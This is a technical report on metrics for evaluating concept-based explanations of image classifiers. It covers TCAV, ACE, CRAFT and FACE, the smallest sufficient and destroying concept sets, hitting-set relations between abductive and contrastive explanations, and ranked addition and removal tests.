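# Evaluation metrics for concept-based explanations of image classifiers

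## What is a concept-based explanation, and which of its claims can be tested?

A concept-based explanation accounts for an image classifier's predictions in terms of visual patterns people can recognise, such as a wheel, a fur texture or a printed word. It lists these patterns, called concepts, and gives each one an importance score, a number that represents its effect on the prediction of a class. For a network that recognises police vans, the list might contain tyres, police logos and asphalt, with high scores for the tyres and logos and a low score for the asphalt. Researchers test the list by adding or removing concepts, in the image or in the network's internal values, and recording how the prediction changes. Evaluation metrics summarise those changes in a few numbers.

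The classifiers are neural networks that compute a raw score, called a logit, for every class from the pixels of a photograph. A last step converts the logits into probabilities. Much of the research uses networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes.

The word "concept" has no settled definition. In *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision*, Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024) survey definitions of a concept as a notion that natural language can describe, a meaningful region of an image, or a high-level feature that people can interpret and that matters to the model's decision. Whether a concept matters to the decision should be tested rather than assumed in the definition, so this report defines a concept more loosely, as a visual pattern that recurs across images. An explanation method represents a concept either as a group of image segments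 or as a direction or subspace among the network's internal values.

### Heatmaps and what they leave out

The older kind of explanation is the heatmap. An attribution method, which is any rule for computing importance scores, scores every pixel in the image. The scores often come from the gradient, which measures how much the class score would change if a pixel changed slightly. Colouring the image by these importance scores shows where the evidence is without identifying it.

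*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard et al., 2022) illustrates the difference with a picture of an astronaut on the Moon that a ResNet50, a standard image network, labels "shovel". The heatmap marks an area of the picture but doesn't explain the mistake. The paper's concept method, also called CRAFT, traces the prediction to two patterns that the researchers named "dirt", which is common in photographs of shovels, and "ski pants", which people wear when they clear snow from a driveway. These patterns make the error understandable, though their names are the researchers' own interpretation of the image crops that the method returned.

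Heatmaps can also mislead people about something as simple as which of two cues a network uses. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each image, and varied how often the caption matched the picture. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions. If accuracy stayed high, the network had relied on the picture, so the test gave an approximate ground truth for which cue mattered more. Fifty online workers looked at heatmaps from these networks and rated how much the picture and the caption mattered. They identified the more important cue 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and were very confident in about the same share of their wrong answers as their right ones.

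Concept-based explanations don't always help people more than heatmaps do. Fel and colleagues showed participants a classifier's predictions with explanations, then asked them to predict its output on new images. Each method's score was the participants' accuracy divided by that of people who had seen no explanations. On a husky-versus-wolf task meant to expose a biased classifier, CRAFT scored 1.53, the best heatmap method 1.34, and ACE, an earlier concept method, 1.15. On a task with leaves, CRAFT scored 1.15 and the best heatmaps 1.13. On a task with two species of fox, no method beat the baseline of 1, and CRAFT scored 0.87, which means people predicted the classifier less accurately with its explanations than with none. Whether an explanation helps people is a separate question from whether it is true of the network, and finding a concept plausible doesn't show that the network uses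 it.

### Looking inside the classifier

Concept methods work on the values that the network computes between the pixels and the class scores. Pick a layer and cut the network there. The part before the cut, h, turns an image x into a list of numbers, its activations, and the part after the cut, g, turns those activations into class scores:

f(x) = g(h(x))

A layer's activations for one image form a point in the layer's activation space, which has one axis per activation. If striped images tend to lie on one side of this space, a direction pointing towards them can represent the concept "striped".

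Kim and colleagues built the first widely used importance score on this idea. An analyst collects pictures of a concept, say striped objects, and a set of random pictures. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets by their activations, and the vector v at right angles to its boundary, pointing to the striped side, is the concept activation vector. For an image x of class k, they then take the derivative of the class score along that vector:

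S(x) = ∇gₖ(h(x)) · v

A positive S(x) means that a small push of the activations towards "striped" raises the score for, say, zebra. The TCAV score (for Testing with Concept Activation Vectors) is the fraction of the class's images for which S(x) is positive:

TCAV = |{x in class k : S(x) > 0}| / |{x in class k}|

The TCAV score uses only the sign of the derivative. A concept that raises the class score slightly in every image therefore gets a TCAV score of 1, while one that raises it a lot in half of them gets 0.5. Kim and colleagues note that the size of the derivative could also be used. Because even a random set of pictures yields a vector, they repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random pictures, and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5.

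TCAV cannot propose concepts. Someone has to think of a concept, such as stripes, and find pictures of it, so a cue that nobody suspects goes untested.

### How ACE finds concepts, step by step

Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) removed that dependence on the analyst in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*. Their method, Automatic Concept-based Explanations (ACE), gathers the example pictures from the class's own images. They applied it to 100 ImageNet classes, including police vans, in Inception-V3, a widely used image network.

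ACE starts with 50 training photographs of police vans and uses a fast algorithm called SLIC to cut each one into segments, which are connected groups of similar pixels. It repeats this at three resolutions, with targets of 15, 50 and 80 segments per photograph, to capture whole objects, parts such as a wheel, and textures such as road surface. This produces about 7,250 segments for the class.

Each segment then goes through the network as a separate image, so a small tyre-shaped patch has to fill the whole input. The paper is inconsistent about how this happens. According to the main text, ACE resizes segments without preserving their proportions, but according to the appendix, it pads them with uniform grey. A tyre on a grey background is unlike anything in the training data. Fel and colleagues argue that such a fill can bias the explanation, and they used rectangular crops in CRAFT instead.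 For every segment, ACE records the activations at a late layer, "mixed_8". Ghorbani and colleagues chose this layer because earlier layers are better for comparing colours and textures, and later ones for comparing objects.

ACE then sorts all the segments into 25 clusters, treating two segments as similar if their activations are close together. It uses k-means, an algorithm that assigns every point to the nearest of k centres and moves the centres until they settle. In each cluster, ACE keeps the 40 segments nearest the centre and discards the rest as outliers. It also drops whole clusters that are too rare. It keeps a cluster if its segments come from more than half of the photographs, if they come from more than a quarter of the photographs and number more than 50, or if they number more than 100. (These counts must refer to the clusters before trimming, since no trimmed cluster has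 more than 40 segments.) Asphalt appears under nearly every police van, so it forms a cluster that passes. A patch of grass that fills many segments of one photograph may also form a tight cluster, but ACE discards it because the segments all come from that photograph.

ACE treats each surviving cluster as a candidate concept. Its last step is to compute that cluster's TCAV score, using the cluster's segments in place of example pictures chosen by an analyst. For police vans, the tyre and the police logo come out as important and the asphalt does not. Other classes gave surprising results, such as "basketball", where the top concept was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues inspected 50 training images of that class and found a jersey in 48. With TCAV alone, an analyst would have had to think of testing jerseys to find this.

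Every stage of the procedure has weaknesses. Segmentation may cut across an object, and segments that the network represents similarly may not look similar to a person. ACE also returns apparent duplicates. For one class it found wavy, calm and shiny sea as three concepts with similarly high scores, and Ghorbani and colleagues could not say whether the network represents them differently. K-means assigns each segment to only one cluster, even when the segment shows both a wheel and the road beneath it.

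### Activations as sums of concepts

Later work recast this clustering as one case of a more general problem. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, stack the activations of n images or crops into a matrix A, one row each, and look for two smaller matrices whose product comes close to it:

A ≈ UVᵀ

The k columns of V are concept vectors, and together they form the concept dictionary. Each row of U holds the concept coefficients of one image, which are the amounts of each concept in it. For a single image, a ≈ u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₖvₖ, where the concepts might be tyre, logo and asphalt. The methods all minimise the squared difference between A and UVᵀ, but they place different constraints on U and V.

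K-means, which ACE uses, restricts each row of U to a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so each image or segment is assigned exactly one concept. Principal component analysis requires the concept vectors to be orthogonal and gives the closest reconstruction of the three methods. However, it permits negative amounts of a concept and can miss a pattern that hardly varies across the class, such as a dog's head in pictures of dogs. Non-negative matrix factorisation, which CRAFT uses, forbids negative entries in both matrices, so concepts can only add up, as the parts of an object do.

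Fel and colleagues' results on a ResNet50 show the trade-off. Principal components had the lowest relative reconstruction error, 0.54, against 0.57 for non-negative factorisation and 0.66 for k-means. But when they extracted concepts from different subsets of the data, the principal components changed far more, scoring 0.38 on a scale where lower is steadier, against 0.14 for non-negative factorisation and 0.08 for k-means. An explanation whose concepts change with the sample is hard to trust, even if it reconstructs well.

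Newer methods often use a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rebuild activations from a few active concepts at a time. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) uses one to build a dictionary that all classes share, so the same "wheel" concept can contribute to several kinds of vehicle. Methods such as CRAFT make a separate dictionary for each class and look for small patches or parts. Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues object that this restricts in advance what a concept can be.

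### Finding concepts and scoring them

Whatever dictionary it uses, the method must still score the importance of each entry, and a close fit to the activations does not show that those scores are correct. Fel and colleagues give the example of grass in photographs of St Bernards. Grass may be a real component of the activations that any good dictionary should contain, yet the network might recognise the dog just as well without it. Finding grass is therefore not an error, but giving it a high importance score is one if the network's behaviour does not support that score.

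The dictionary can also be wrong. In *FACE*, Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025) took images that a ResNet-34 classified correctly, replaced their activations A with the reconstruction UVᵀ, and ran the rest of the network on that. With CRAFT's dictionary, accuracy on the class "Train" fell from 100% to 40%. This happened because the factorisation minimises the activation error δ while weighting all directions equally. In a linear last layer with weights W, that error changes the logits by Wδ, which can be large even for a small δ if it lies in a sensitive direction.

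Their own method, FACE, adds a penalty for changed predictions to the factorisation, so its perfect accuracy in the same test is close to what it was built to achieve. The difference is also less dramatic on average than for trains. Over ten ImageNet classes on this network, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and reconstructed predictions (zero for identical probabilities) was 0.240 for CRAFT and 0.220 for FACE. A more telling result is that ICE, another method based on non-negative factorisation, had the smallest reconstruction error of the three but the largest divergence, 0.359.

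A flawed dictionary also makes the scores computed from it unreliable. Bhusal and colleagues report that, for pictures of rabbits, CRAFT ranks the head first, while FACE ranks the fur of the body first. Both rankings use the same importance score, so they differ because the two methods use different concepts.

### Three requirements, one of them about the network

Ghorbani and colleagues set out three properties that a concept-based explanation should have, rather than define a concept precisely. Meaningfulness requires that an example of a concept make sense on its own and that different people attach similar meanings to it. Coherency requires that examples of one concept look alike and differ from those of other concepts. Importance requires that the concept's presence be necessary for predicting the class correctly.

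Meaningfulness and coherency concern human perception, and Ghorbani and colleagues tested them on people. Thirty participants identified the odd one out among six images 99% of the time with ACE's concepts and 97% of the time with concepts that humans had labelled. Participants also chose the more meaningful of two sets, one with four segments of the same concept and the other with four random segments from the same class. They picked the concept in 95.6% of cases, although random segments are a weak baseline. When participants described a concept in one word, 56% on average used the most common word or a synonym of it.

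None of those results shows whether the classifier uses a concept. The network may ignore asphalt even though it is a meaningful and coherent concept. Metrics based on adding and removing concepts test importance, and they don't rely on a person's sense of what looks right. Importance is part of a broader requirement, faithfulness, which Kumar and Ahuja (2026) define in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* as representing the model's internal computation. They argue that checking faithfulness in full requires a surrogate, a simpler function that recomputes the output from the concepts.

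ACE's own importance score, TCAV, does not show that a concept is necessary, as Ghorbani and colleagues require. TCAV uses a derivative to record whether a tiny push towards a concept would raise the class score. This cannot show what happens when the concept is gone, because the score may rise with a little more "police logo" and still be high enough for the right answer with no logo at all. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore followed the TCAV scores with an experiment that removed the concepts from the images.

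## What are the smallest sufficient and smallest destroying sets of concepts?

Ghorbani and colleagues adapted their removal experiment from research on heatmaps. In *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, Dabkowski and Gal (2017) defined the smallest sufficient region as the smallest part of an image that allows a confident classification on its own, and the smallest destroying region as the smallest part whose removal prevents it. Ghorbani and colleagues replaced these regions of pixels with sets of concepts.

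### The pixel versions

Dabkowski and Gal illustrate the two regions with a photograph of seals. The smallest sufficient region shows part of one seal's face, with whiskers. The classifier labels it "seal" with over 90% confidence, although a person would find it hard to recognise. The smallest destroying region is much larger because a single face is enough for the classifier, so the region has to cover all the seals.

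Anyone who removes part of an image has to put something in its place, and every replacement adds evidence of its own. A green patch may look like grass and raise the score for giraffes. The problem is worse when an algorithm chooses the shape of the mask. Dabkowski and Gal show a mask that changes a photograph of a tabby cat almost invisibly, yet the classifier no longer recognises the cat. For their evaluation metric they therefore cropped the image instead of masking it. They take the tightest rectangle that contains the whole region, stretch it to the classifier's input size, and record the probability of the class. The score is

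s(a, p) = log(max(a, 0.05)) − log(p)

where a is the rectangle's share of the image area and p is the probability. Lower is better, and the floor of 0.05 keeps very small crops from producing unstable values. With natural logarithms, a crop that covers a quarter of the image and gets a probability of 0.8 scores −1.39 + 0.22 = −1.16. The whole image with a probability of 0.9 scores 0 + 0.11 = 0.11, so the crop wins easily.

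The score only approximates the definition, because it trades area against probability and sets no minimum confidence. A crop covering 5% of the image with a probability of 0.3 scores −1.79, which beats the quarter-size crop even though the classifier is no longer confident. The same effect appears in the published averages for the GoogLeNet network on ImageNet, where the whole image averaged 1.366 and a centred box covering half of it averaged 0.645. The smaller area alone accounts for 0.693 of the 0.721 improvement, so the classifier recognised the class hardly any better from the box. Boxes around gradient heatmaps averaged 0.451, boxes from Dabkowski and Gal's mask-drawing network averaged 0.318, and boxes that people had drawn around the object averaged 0.284.

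Cropping works best when the important pixels are close together. If they lie in opposite corners, a rectangular crop that keeps them includes everything between them. Cropping also can't remove a destroying region from the middle of an image. A van's wheels, windows and logo are scattered across the image, so tests that remove concepts need to fill in the removed pixels.

### Definitions for one image and one fill

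Ghorbani and colleagues define the concept versions only in words. The smallest sufficient concepts (SSC) are the smallest set of concepts that is enough to predict the class, and the smallest destroying concepts (SDC) are the smallest set whose removal causes a wrong prediction. Some notation makes both definitions exact for a single image.

Let C be the set of k concepts in the image, and suppose that every segment belongs to one of them. Choose a fill, such as uniform grey, and keep it fixed. For any subset S of C, make a picture that shows the segments of the concepts in S and covers everything else with the fill. Write v(S) = 1 if the classifier gives this picture the same class as the original, which we assume is the correct one, and v(S) = 0 if it does not. Then:

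SSC: the smallest S with v(S) = 1

SDC: the smallest D with v(C \ D) = 0

Here C \ D means the concepts that remain after removing D. Several sets may tie for smallest, so the SSC has a unique size but may not be a unique set. The definitions also require that the fill used to replace removed concepts not look like the class. If the classifier classifies a completely grey image as "police van", the empty set is already sufficient. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) notes this case for pixels.

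Ghorbani and colleagues define the sets by the predicted label, whereas Dabkowski and Gal wanted a confident classification. The difference matters because a set can preserve the label even if the model's confidence drops. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (2025), which searches for minimal sets of pixels, warns that the model's confidence on sufficient sets is sometimes very low. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020) avoids this by counting a set of pixels as sufficient only if the probability of the class reaches a chosen threshold τ. Raising τ can enlarge the SSC and shrink the SDC, but never the reverse.

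These definitions apply to one image, while ACE explains a whole class. A van photographed from an angle that hides its logo has a different SSC from a van whose logo is visible. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore report how accuracy changes over many images as they add or remove concepts in a fixed order, instead of reporting a set for each class. Later papers loosened the definitions further. *Instance-wise or Class-wise?* (2021) describes the SSC as a set that is enough for a prediction, but not necessarily the smallest one, and *Sparse Subspace Clustering for Concept Discovery (SSCCD)* (2022) runs the SDC test by removing concepts one after another.

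### Why researchers follow a ranking

This loosening is meant to save computation. An exhaustive search runs the classifier once for each of the 2ᵏ subsets of k concepts. Ten concepts need 1,024 runs per image, which is feasible, but 25, the number of clusters ACE starts with, need about 33.5 million. Testing small sets first helps if the smallest qualifying set is small. With 25 concepts, there are only 2,626 sets of up to three members, but 68,406 of up to five. Exact search is infeasible with pixels in place of concepts.

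Researchers instead add concepts in order of importance. They start from a picture made only of fill, reveal the top-ranked concept, run the classifier, reveal the next, and continue. For the destroying test they start from the full picture and cover concepts in the same order. Each direction takes at most k steps. Let A be the number of concepts added when the right class first appears, and R the number removed when it first disappears. Then

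size of SSC ≤ A and size of SDC ≤ R

because the first A concepts form a sufficient set and the first R form a destroying set. The smallest such sets cannot be larger, though they may be a good deal smaller.

*Explaining Image Classifiers using Statistical Fault Localization* (2019) describes this gap for pixels. Its algorithm adds pixels in ranked order until the classifier predicts the original class again, and by then some pixels added early may be unnecessary. According to the paper, there should be little redundancy because highly ranked pixels have larger effects. This is reasonable if the ranking is reliable, but an evaluation that compares rankings cannot assume that they are.

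*What made you do this?* (2018) works backwards from the full input, masking the least important features first so that a core of sufficient evidence remains. The overinterpretation paper speeds this up for ImageNet by masking many pixels at a time. The faster search is guaranteed to return sufficient sets, but they may be larger than those from the slower search, so their sizes are upper bounds too.

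### A police van that the classifier can recognise in two ways

Suppose a classifier predicts "police van" if an image contains the logo, or both a wheel and a window. The SSC is the logo alone. The SDC has two members, the logo and either the wheel or the window, because the prediction stays the same if the logo remains or if the wheel and window both remain.

If the concepts are ranked wheel, window, logo, adding the wheel has no effect and then adding the window produces "police van", so the count for the sufficient set is two. When the concepts are removed in the same order, the prediction changes only once the logo is gone, so the count for the destroying set is three. Both counts are too high by one.

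| Ranking | Concepts added until "police van" appears | Concepts removed until it disappears |
|---|---|---|
| wheel, window, logo | 2 | 3 |
| wheel, logo, window | 2 | 2 |
| logo, wheel, window | 1 | 2 |
| True minimum | 1 | 2 |

The ranking that starts with the logo gets both numbers right, but for some classifiers no ranking can. Take a classifier that outputs "police van" if it detects the logo and the lettering together, or if it detects a wheel, a window and a roof light together. The SSC is {logo, lettering}. The SDC also has two members, but it must take one from each group, for example {logo, wheel}. The top two concepts in a ranking can't match both sets, so even an explanation based on full knowledge of this classifier would be one concept too high on one of the tests.

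A low count therefore proves that a small set exists, but a high count may mean either that the classifier needs many concepts or only that the ranking put them in an unhelpful order.

### Why a destroying set must meet every sufficient set

Monotonicity means that if a set of visible concepts leads the classifier to predict "police van", every larger set that contains it does too. Under this condition, a destroying set must share at least one concept with every sufficient set.

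To see why, suppose that D shares no concepts with some sufficient set S. Removing D leaves all of S in the picture, perhaps with other concepts. Those extra concepts cannot change the prediction, so the classifier still predicts "police van" and D is not a destroying set. Conversely, if D shares at least one concept with every sufficient set, then the concepts left after removing D are not a sufficient set, because they share none with D. D is therefore a destroying set.

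In the three-concept example, the minimal sufficient sets, which stop being sufficient if any concept is removed, are {logo} and {wheel, window}. A destroying set must contain at least one concept from each, so the smallest are {logo, wheel} and {logo, window}. This gives the SDC without any removal tests. Conversely, the minimal sets that share a concept with both {logo, wheel} and {logo, window} are the sufficient sets {logo} and {wheel, window}.

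Logicians who study classifiers call a minimal sufficient set an abductive explanation and a minimal set that can change the prediction a contrastive explanation. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) states the general relationship between them, which builds on work by Reiter. Each abductive explanation is a minimal hitting set of the contrastive ones, and vice versa. A minimal hitting set shares at least one member with every set in a collection, and no longer does so if any of its members is removed. A worked example in *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* (2021) has the same structure as the police van. Its abductive explanations are {1, 2} and {3}, and its contrastive ones are {1, 3} and {2, 3}.

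Comparing the two sizes shows how the classifier combines evidence. When the SSC is small and the SDC is larger, as for the van, other concepts can support the same prediction if some are removed. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) gives an example of the opposite pattern, in which the only abductive explanation is {2, 3} and the contrastive ones are {2} and {3}. That classifier's answer requires both features, so losing either one changes it.

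Monotonicity also gives a lower bound on the size of the SDC, which can be compared with the count from ranked removal. If an image contains q sufficient sets with no concepts in common, a destroying set needs at least one concept from each, so the SDC has at least q members. *Minimal Sufficient Views* (2024) looks for such non-overlapping sets among image regions, using a fixed fill, until the rest of the image is no longer sufficient. For the van, {logo} and {wheel, window} don't overlap, so the SDC has at least two members, and a ranked removal that stops at two has found a smallest destroying set.

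An image classifier may well break this rule, however. Suppose the logo alone gives "police van", the logo and window give "ambulance", and all three concepts give "police van". Covering the wheel alone then destroys the prediction, even though the sufficient set {logo} does not contain the wheel.

### Sufficient whatever else disappears

*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) applies the logicians' definitions to concepts, removing them from activations rather than from pixels. The concepts are 150 to 300 English words, each represented by a vector from CLIP, a model that places images and captions in one shared space. A linear map carries the classifier's activations into that space, where an erasure procedure sets the strength of the chosen concepts to zero. A second map carries the result back, and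 the last part of the classifier turns it into a label.

Let v(T) = 1 now mean that the prediction survives when the procedure erases every concept outside T. Canizales and colleagues' definitions are then:

X is sufficient if v(T) = 1 for every T that contains X

D is contrastive if v(C \ E) = 0 for at least one E contained in D

An abductive explanation is a sufficient set that contains no smaller sufficient set, and a contrastive explanation is defined the same way for destroying sets. Neither has to be the smallest such set overall. For the van, {wheel, window} and {logo} are both abductive explanations, but only {logo} is the SSC.

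This notion of sufficiency is stricter than a test with one fill, which covers only the case where everything outside X is removed. An abductive explanation must hold for every combination of the other concepts being present or absent. In the ambulance example, {logo} passes the fill test but is not an abductive explanation, because restoring the window changes the answer. The abductive explanations are {logo, wheel} and {wheel, window}, and the contrastive ones are {wheel} and {logo, window}. The hitting-set relation holds again, and under the stricter definition it does not require monotonicity.

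The original definition for raw features is even stricter, because it requires the prediction to stay the same whatever values the other features take. For an image, that means any content in the remaining pixels. In the concept version, every other concept is either left as it was in the image or erased. A set can therefore qualify even if adding a red cross to the side of the van would change the prediction.

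Even this weaker requirement is infeasible to check directly for a large vocabulary. With 300 concepts and a candidate set of ten, there are 2²⁹⁰ combinations of the other 290 to test. Canizales and colleagues therefore assume monotonicity, which makes erasing all the other concepts the hardest case, so a single run of the last part of the classifier is enough. Their algorithms thus perform the same check as a fill test with erasure as the fill, and the stronger guarantee depends on monotonicity.

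They tested the assumption on the 50 explanations that applied to the most images in each of several groups. For five images per explanation, they restored up to ten random concepts one at a time and recorded how often the prediction stayed the same. The rate ranged from 99.1%, for lakes that a VGG19 network mistook for pasture, to 52.5%, for rivers that a ResNet18 mistook for annual crops. For cars that a ResNet18 classified correctly, it was 72.2%. The test concentrates on heavily erased activations, where failures are most likely, so the rates probably underestimate how often the assumption holds. Even so, the paper's conclusion that it holds in the great majority of cases does not fit the result for rivers.

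Contrastive explanations depend less on the monotonicity assumption. Canizales and colleagues prove that the simple check identifies them correctly without it if one also checks every smaller set inside the candidate. Their faster algorithm instead tries dropping only one concept at a time, so without monotonicity it could stop at a set that still contains a smaller contrastive one.

### How the search works and what it costs

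This faster algorithm, XpEnum, uses the hitting-set relation to avoid trying every subset. It repeatedly picks a minimal set of concepts that includes at least one from each contrastive explanation found so far and does not contain any abductive explanation already found. It keeps those concepts, erases the rest, and runs the classifier. If the prediction stays the same, it shrinks the kept set to an abductive explanation. If the prediction changes, it shrinks the erased set to a contrastive explanation.

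On the three-concept van, the search might go as follows:

1. With nothing found yet, XpEnum proposes the empty set. The prediction fails with everything erased, and dropping unnecessary concepts from the erased set leaves {window, logo} as a contrastive explanation.
2. It proposes {window}, which meets that set. The window is not enough, so the erased concepts, {wheel, logo}, are a second contrastive explanation.
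3. It proposes {logo}, which meets both. The prediction survives, so {logo} is an abductive explanation.
4. It proposes {wheel, window}, the remaining way to meet both without the logo. The prediction survives again.
5. No further proposal is possible, so the list is complete.

If the program always proposes the smallest available set, and monotonicity holds, the first abductive explanation it finds is an SSC. Every sufficient set must share at least one concept with each destroying set, so none can be smaller than the smallest set that does this for the destroying sets found so far. Given enough time, XpEnum could find a true minimum without testing all 2ᵏ subsets. Canizales and colleagues stopped it after 250 rounds per image, so their lists may be incomplete.

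They compared XpEnum with two alternatives. NaiveEnum tries every set of concepts up to a chosen size, which they set at two. XpSatEnum takes the explanations that XpEnum found for individual images and tries each one on all the other images in the group. For groups of 700 images, XpEnum took 5 to 10 minutes with the two erasure methods that need less computation, and NaiveEnum took 1.5 to 2 hours. XpSatEnum averaged about two hours with one of those methods and five hours with the other.

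The third erasure method, LEACE, computes a new transformation for each combination of concepts it erases. It is meant to prevent any linear classifier from detecting the erased concepts. With LEACE, XpEnum often exceeded the ten-hour limit, in many cases before finding any abductive explanation.

### What the explanations look like in practice

The experiments covered a ResNet18, a VGG19 and CLIP itself, with photographs of ten kinds of animals and objects and satellite images of ten kinds of land. Images rarely had only one minimal set. For correctly classified cars on the ResNet18, XpEnum found an average of 42.5 abductive and 8 contrastive explanations per image with Ortho, the team's own erasure method. With XpSatEnum, the averages rose to about 548 and 1,602. Still, a few sets recurred across many images. In each of the four groups the paper examines most closely, five or fewer explanations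 were enough to cover every image when using at least one of the erasure methods.

Some of these common explanations make sense, such as "taxi", which was sufficient in 86% of the car images, but others don't. For satellite images that VGG19 correctly classified as annual crops, the word "modest" alone was sufficient in 96% of cases. Even a minimal set can consist of a badly named direction in activation space. Canizales and colleagues suspect that some of the implausible results come from the linear map between VGG19 and CLIP, which fits less well than the others.

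The number of concepts that must be erased to destroy a prediction also depends partly on the erasure method. For the same cars, the most frequent contrastive explanation with Ortho had six concepts and applied to 19% of the images, while with LEACE the single concept "civic" applied to 88%. Ortho makes the smallest change to the activations that sets the erased concepts to zero and keeps the strengths of all the others, so related concepts can still provide much the same evidence.

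Erasing a concept reduces its strength to zero in CLIP's space but can leave most of it in the activations the classifier receives. Canizales and colleagues trained a separate linear model to measure how strongly a concept was present in the classifier's original activation space. In one check, on images with wheels but no ears, the measured strength of "wheels" was 0.92 before any change. It fell to 0.79 after they erased "wheels" and mapped the activations back, and to 0.84 when they erased "ears" instead.

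Canizales and colleagues also tested their contrastive explanations on images, using an image generator to edit the named concepts out of photographs, such as the sea and freight around ships or the driver and parking area around cars. The classifiers still predicted the original class for 96% of the edited images. The removed concepts were also still present in the activations, which the team attributes to the network inferring them from context. The vector for "sea" may also overlap with the network's evidence for ships, so that erasing it from the activations removes some of that evidence too, while editing the photograph leaves the ship intact. Under either explanation, a set of concepts that destroys a prediction when removed from the activations may not do so when removed from the picture.

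## How are these sets estimated from segmented images?

Ghorbani and colleagues ranked ACE's concepts for each class by TCAV score. They then added or removed concepts in order of rank, and estimated the size of the sets by counting how many they had to add before the classifier's accuracy recovered, or remove before it collapsed.

### The procedure

The first stage is the ACE pipeline, which gives each of the 100 ImageNet classes a list of concepts with TCAV scores. The second stage tests the ranked concepts on new photographs:

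1. Draw 1,000 photographs at random from the ImageNet validation images of the same 100 classes. That is ten per class on average.
2. Cut each photograph with SLIC at ACE's three resolutions, which gives about 145 segments (15 + 50 + 80).
3. Run every segment through Inception-V3 as a separate image and record its activations at the layer "mixed_8".
4. Assign each segment to the concept whose example segments are closest to it in activation space.
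5. For the addition test, start from a blank picture. Reveal all segments of the concept with the highest TCAV score and classify the result, then reveal the next concept, and so on.
6. For the removal test, start from the whole photograph and cover the concepts in the same order.
7. After each step, record the share of photographs that the classifier gets right.

In symbols, let yᵢ be the correct class of photograph i, and let xᵢ⁺(m) be the picture that shows only its first m concepts. With n photographs, the addition curve is

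Add(m) = |{i : the classifier predicts yᵢ for xᵢ⁺(m)}| / n

The removal curve has the same form, with the first m concepts covered instead of shown. If the classifier gets a photograph right when only the first five concepts are shown, that photograph has a sufficient set of at most five concepts, so Add(5) is a lower bound on the share of photographs whose SSC has at most five members. Similarly, the share of correctly classified photographs that the classifier gets wrong once the first five concepts are covered is a lower bound on the share whose SDC has at most five members.

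### One photograph, with invented numbers

Suppose ACE has found six concepts for police vans, and the test photograph shows a van from behind, with no logo visible. The numbers and predictions in this example are invented.

Step 4 assigns about 145 segments to the six concepts. No segment is closest to "police logo", so that concept is empty. A strip of overcast sky resembles none of the six, but every segment must be assigned to a concept, so it goes to the nearest one, "asphalt". One pixel on the edge of a wheel belongs to three segments, one from each resolution. The two smaller segments are assigned to "tyre", and the largest, which also includes a lot of road, is assigned to "asphalt". In this example, a pixel becomes visible when the test adds any of its concepts and disappears when the test removes any of them.

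| Step | Concept (TCAV score) | Visible after adding | Prediction | Visible after removing | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0% | other | 100% | police van |
| 1 | police logo (0.95) | 0% | other | 100% | police van |
| 2 | tyre (0.90) | 6% | other | 94% | police van |
| 3 | window (0.80) | 20% | minibus | 80% | police van |
| 4 | roof light (0.75) | 24% | police van | 76% | minibus |
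| 5 | white bodywork (0.60) | 60% | police van | 40% | other |
| 6 | asphalt (0.30) | 100% | police van | 0% | other |

The classifier first predicts the right class at step 4 of the addition test and stops predicting it at step 4 of the removal test, so both sets are estimated to have four members, though the smallest sets may have fewer. On the addition curve, the photograph counts as misclassified for the first three steps and as correctly classified from the fourth onwards.

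### Results with five concepts

Ghorbani and colleagues report that the top five concepts are enough to reach "within 80% of the original accuracy". This probably means that accuracy reaches about 80% of its original value, because the more literal reading, a drop of no more than 80 percentage points, would hardly be worth reporting. If the network classified 750 of the 1,000 whole photographs correctly, it would still classify about 600 correctly from five concepts. Removing the same five concepts made the network misclassify more than 80% of the photographs it had originally classified correctly, or more than 600 of the 750 in this example.

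An early version of the paper supports this reading. In *Automating interpretability*, where the method is still called DTCAV, Ghorbani, Wexler and Kim (2019) write that five concepts are enough for "reaching 90% of the original accuracy". This wording is clearer than in the later version, but the accuracy figure and the removal result are both different. Removing the top five concepts eliminated more than 60% of the correct predictions according to the draft's text, and around 70% of the original accuracy according to a caption.

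Between the draft and the published version, the addition result fell by about ten points and the removal result rose by ten to twenty. With 1,000 photographs and an accuracy near 80%, sampling error is only about plus or minus 2.5 points. The draft doesn't give the size of its test set, so a small sample could explain some of the difference. At least one part of the procedure also changed: the size cut-offs for keeping clusters were 40 and 80 segments in the draft, and 50 and 100 in the published version. A replication within ten points of the published figures would therefore be a reasonable success.

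The curves are also averages over 100 classes, with about ten photographs per class, so they can't show whether the ranking for any single class, such as police vans, is good.

### What the two controls rule out

Ghorbani and colleagues repeated both tests with the concepts in random order and in reverse order, from the lowest TCAV score up.

The random order tests whether any five concepts would work equally well. A photograph contains a lot of redundant evidence, so the classifier may recognise a van once it sees enough of the picture, whichever parts those are. If so, accuracy would rise as fast with a random order as with the TCAV order. In the draft, Ghorbani and colleagues found that the random order had an effect between those of the top and bottom concepts, so the ranking carries information.

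The reverse order is most useful in the removal test because covering parts of a photograph can confuse a classifier whatever was underneath, as the covered patches look like nothing in its training data. If that fully explained the damage, covering the five lowest-ranked concepts should do about as much as covering the five highest, but the draft reports that it had minimal impact. In the draft's addition test, the bottom five concepts gave 20% accuracy, far below the 90% for the top five but also far above chance, so the low-ranked segments evidently contain some evidence for the class.

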